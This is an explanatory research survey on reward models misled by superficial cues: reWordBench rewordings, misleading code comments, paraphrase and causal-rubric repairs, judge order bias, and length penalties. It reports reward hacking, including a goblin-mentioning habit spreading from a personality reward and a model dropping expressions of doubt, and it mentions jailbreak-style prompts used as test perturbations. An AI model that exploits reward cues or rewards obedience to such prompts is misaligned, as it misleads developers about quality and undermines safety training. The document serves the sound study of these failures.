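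Long and colleagues did not test the models in the ordinary alphabet, so nobody can calculate an accuracy gap from their results. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4. Even if it would score 100% in the ordinary alphabet, scrambling lowered its accuracy by at most 0.8 points at the narrow spacing and 2.7 at the wide one. GLM-5.3's score of 29.5% is harder to interpret. If the model would score 35% in the ordinary alphabet, it is bad at these puzzles in general (underfitting), but if it would score 95%, it probably relies on the familiar order.

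GLM-5.3's 29-point drop between the two spacings cannot settle this, because both used a scrambled alphabet. The wider spacing also makes the puzzles harder for people.

Ambiguous puzzles may have lowered some of the scores. At the wider spacing, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that require correcting a wrong letter, but averaged about 75% on the other five kinds. On the same kind of puzzle, all ten of GPT-4's errors with code had followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so a model that consistently chose another reasonable rule would score close to zero.

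High scores may also be partly due to memorisation, because the alphabet and many of the puzzles have been public since 2023. Long and colleagues used no other alphabet, so they could not repeat Webb and colleagues' check with new puzzles.

The amount of reasoning also affects the result. At the narrow spacing, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with low reasoning effort (64 errors out of 600) and 99.2% with high effort (5 errors). The other four models ran only at their providers' default settings. More reasoning might raise their scores too, so the differences between models in the table may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

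## Reward models tested on reworded answers

A spurious cue can do more harm in a reward model than in the models described so far, because developers use reward models to train other models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score for quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI has marked the better one. A standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

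P(response 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

A reward model scores responses, and the logistic function converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, so random guessing gets about 50%.

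During training, a reward model scores the responses a language model writes, and high-scoring responses become more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for a cue, the language model learns to produce that cue.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often from GPT-5.1 onward, and traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward favoured outputs containing either word over outputs for the same task without them. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI did not compare edited copies of the same output, so the outputs with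 goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage.

### Twenty-eight changes

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better.

| Type | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates (9) | Quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a Twitter handle, a web address, empty phrases, text to ignore before or after the prompt, two ciphers | "Dolphin and shark." becomes "Dolphin and shark ." |
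| Everyday noise (10) | Paraphrase, translation to Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, look-alike characters, five kinds of typo, a missing word | "live in the ocean" becomes "inhabit the sea" |
| Changes for one subject (9) | Four changes to Python programs, one to the format of mathematics answers, four prompts that try to get around safety rules | A comment, "# bad", after every line of a program |

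Most of the changes affect both responses in a pair equally, so any loss of style should cancel out. *DynaCF* (2026) instead rewrites only the preferred response and counts how often the reward model's preference flips. A reward model could therefore score worse for reasonably preferring the original style.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models from late 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. The table gives accuracy before and after some of the changes for two of the scoring models and for Skywork-Critic, one of the three that pick between responses.

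| Change | GRM 3B | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 90% → 76% | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 93% → 80% | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" on both programs | 96% → 90% | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" on the preferred program, "# good" on the other | 96% → 10% | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
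| Each program followed by the other one | 96% → 47% | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Of the seven models that score each response separately, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Accuracy below chance

When the comments were misleading, eight of the ten models scored below 50%. If the altered items only made a model choose at random, it would score about 50%. A model that scores 10% must be distinguishing the two responses and usually choosing the wrong one.

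The earlier formulas for shortcut use show why this is stronger evidence. Suppose a misleading cue decides a share *L* of the altered items, and the model does at least as well as guessing on the rest. Its accuracy *p* is then at least (1 − *L*)/2, so:

*L* ≥ 1 − 2*p*

An accuracy of 10% means the cue decided at least 80% of the items. At 50% accuracy, the cue may have decided none of them, because harder items could explain the whole loss.

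However, RewardBench's original programs did not have these comments, so the result shows that comments can mislead the models, but not that the models' original scores depended on them. Swapping the answer formats gives better evidence about the original scores, because every preferred mathematics answer in RewardBench appears in a box and every rejected one under the heading "# Answer". Skywork-Reward 8B lost 22 points when Wu and colleagues swapped the two. If the swap had no other effect, the format had determined about 22% of the model's original choices, even though its accuracy stayed well above 50% after the swap.

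Accuracy can also fall below chance because the edit changed which response is better. Misleading comments make a program worse, though most programmers would still prefer working code with misleading comments to broken code with comments that praise it. Scores were nearly unchanged when both programs had "# bad" comments, which rules out the simpler explanation that the comments were too unfamiliar for the models to handle.

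A model may also apply a different standard from the benchmark's. One safety prompt instructs a chatbot to play an amoral character who never refuses, but RewardBench counts refusal as the better response. On these items, the accuracy of one model that compares responses fell from 91% to 8%. The model may have rewarded obedience to the prompt, which is a serious safety failure but not necessarily reliance on a superficial cue. Another change adds the preferred response as a quotation before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The preferred response could then look disobedient because it repeats this text, which might explain why one model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%.

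Low accuracy can also come from how researchers select the altered items, as it did with Sturm's filtered recordings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs that a model ranks correctly and uses the model's gradients to rewrite them until the preference reverses, making up to 15 attempts. This measures how easily an attacker can fool the model.

### Repairing the model to test the diagnosis

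Wu and colleagues next trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They used a set of rated responses and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each one. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* with rating *s*, and a paraphrase *y′*, the training minimised:

(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + 10(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y′*))²

The first term fits the score *R* to the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The comparison models were a standard model trained without paraphrases and one trained with the paraphrases as extra rated responses. The table shows accuracy on original items, then on altered ones.

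| RewardBench category | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Similar scores for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle, the accuracy gap between original and altered items fell from about 16.5 points to 8.7. Lower accuracy on the originals accounted for 4.2 points of this drop, and higher accuracy on the altered items for only 3.6. On Safety, the gap shrank even though accuracy fell on both sets. A smaller gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

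Changes that the training did not include provide better evidence. On Chat Hard, the average loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the loss from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Perhaps some paraphrases blurred the subtle differences between the responses, in which case no reward model could keep its accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the repaired model was more useful. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Llama 3 70B then compared the selected responses and rated the repaired model's choice better in up to 59% of cases. When the two responses differed by at most three tokens in length, the figures in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each of these came from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margins of error are 6 to 10 points. Llama 3 70B had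 also written the paraphrases, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own style.

This success supports the diagnosis that the standard model relied on wording. If the altered items had only been harder, or if the edits had changed the right answers, learning to ignore wording probably wouldn't have improved choices among ordinary responses. Extra data alone doesn't explain the smaller gaps, since using the same paraphrases as additional examples helped less. But it is still unclear which features of the wording misled the model, and the penalty might also have helped by making the scores less noisy in general.

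### Causal rubrics

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, object that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content of a response, and that paraphrases do not cover the variety of styles found in practice. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then creates two kinds of training pairs:

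- **Causal pairs:** the language model rewrites a response to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- **Neutral pairs:** two existing responses appear under an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

In a neutral pair, the responses differ in length and style, but neither answers the question, so these differences should not raise either score. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, training minimises −½[ln σ(*d*) + ln σ(−*d*)], where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. This loss is smallest when *d* is zero.

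Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of the 28 changes in reWordBench, which was not public at the time. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data. In the version of Crome reported below, Gemma 3 27B chose the qualities and rewrote the responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Altered items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
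| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome is more accurate than RRM on both the original and altered sets, but the gap between the two sets is almost the same for both models. Training on causal pairs alone produced less robust models than adding any kind of neutral pair. The best results on altered items came from a different kind of neutral pair, in which the language model rewrote the rejected response to match the preferred response's content but kept the rejected response's style.

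Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a causal quality does not affect the spurious features. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when making a response clearer also changes its length.

### Who decides what is causal

The two methods differ in which features they treat as causal and which as spurious. Training on paraphrases treats whatever a paraphrase preserves as causal, which means an answer's meaning should affect its reward but its wording should not. In practice, Llama 3 70B's paraphrases determined what counted as meaning and what counted as wording. Someone who values clear writing might reasonably object to treating wording as spurious.

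Crome can count clarity as causal if the language model lists it, but the training doesn't emphasise qualities that the language model leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) found this problem in grading criteria written by language models, where a poor response can get full marks if the list omits an essential criterion. Crome also scored higher on RewardBench when Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the qualities and did the rewriting (87.8%) than when Gemma did (85.2%).

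*BiasReducer* (2026) instead uses 1,000 unedited pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. This avoids editing mistakes, but a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right.

More preference data cannot fully determine whether a feature is spurious. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preferences, so a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

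### Newer reward models and AI judges

Some newer reward models are much harder to mislead with style. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better response also has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which the worse response does. The table uses scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The last three models come from the series introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
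|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B, older version | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The older model's 42.1% accuracy on the hard pairs is below chance, so style probably caused it to choose the wrong answer on at least 16% of them. The best newer model's accuracy was only 4 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones.

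Hard pairs of this kind would not reveal a reward model that has learned to dislike long responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *One Bias After Another* by lengthening correct mathematics answers. An older reward model became more likely to choose the correct answer, while several newer ones became less likely to. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

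Other cues still affect the newer models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% across the five models tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and uncertainty by removing one direction from a model's internal activity. This did not work for agreement with users, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

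Language models that judge other models' responses can also change their verdicts when the responses are reordered or the prompt is reworded. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), swapping the order of two responses changed 19 to 47 of 100 verdicts by four small judges. Repeating the original order changed none, so random variation cannot explain the changes. A larger recent judge, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording the prompt almost always reduced agreement more than repeating it.

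### Training a language model on a repaired reward

Removing one cue from a reward can make a language model exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B as the reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Expressions of doubt make responses longer, and reward models already tend to penalise them, so a length penalty further rewards dropping them.

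A benchmark of fixed response pairs may not detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shift to another cue and a harmful overcorrection can all produce identical benchmark results, even if the benchmark uses perfect quality scores. The proof keeps the reward model and the benchmark the same and varies only the starting language model. That model determines which responses training can reach, and the benchmark may contain no similar responses.

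They recommend training a language model on the repaired reward, or using the reward to select among the model's responses, and then measuring both the quality of the resulting responses and other possible cues in them. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with users. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to confirm a successful repair. Even a full set of these measurements would cover only the cues that the researchers thought to track.
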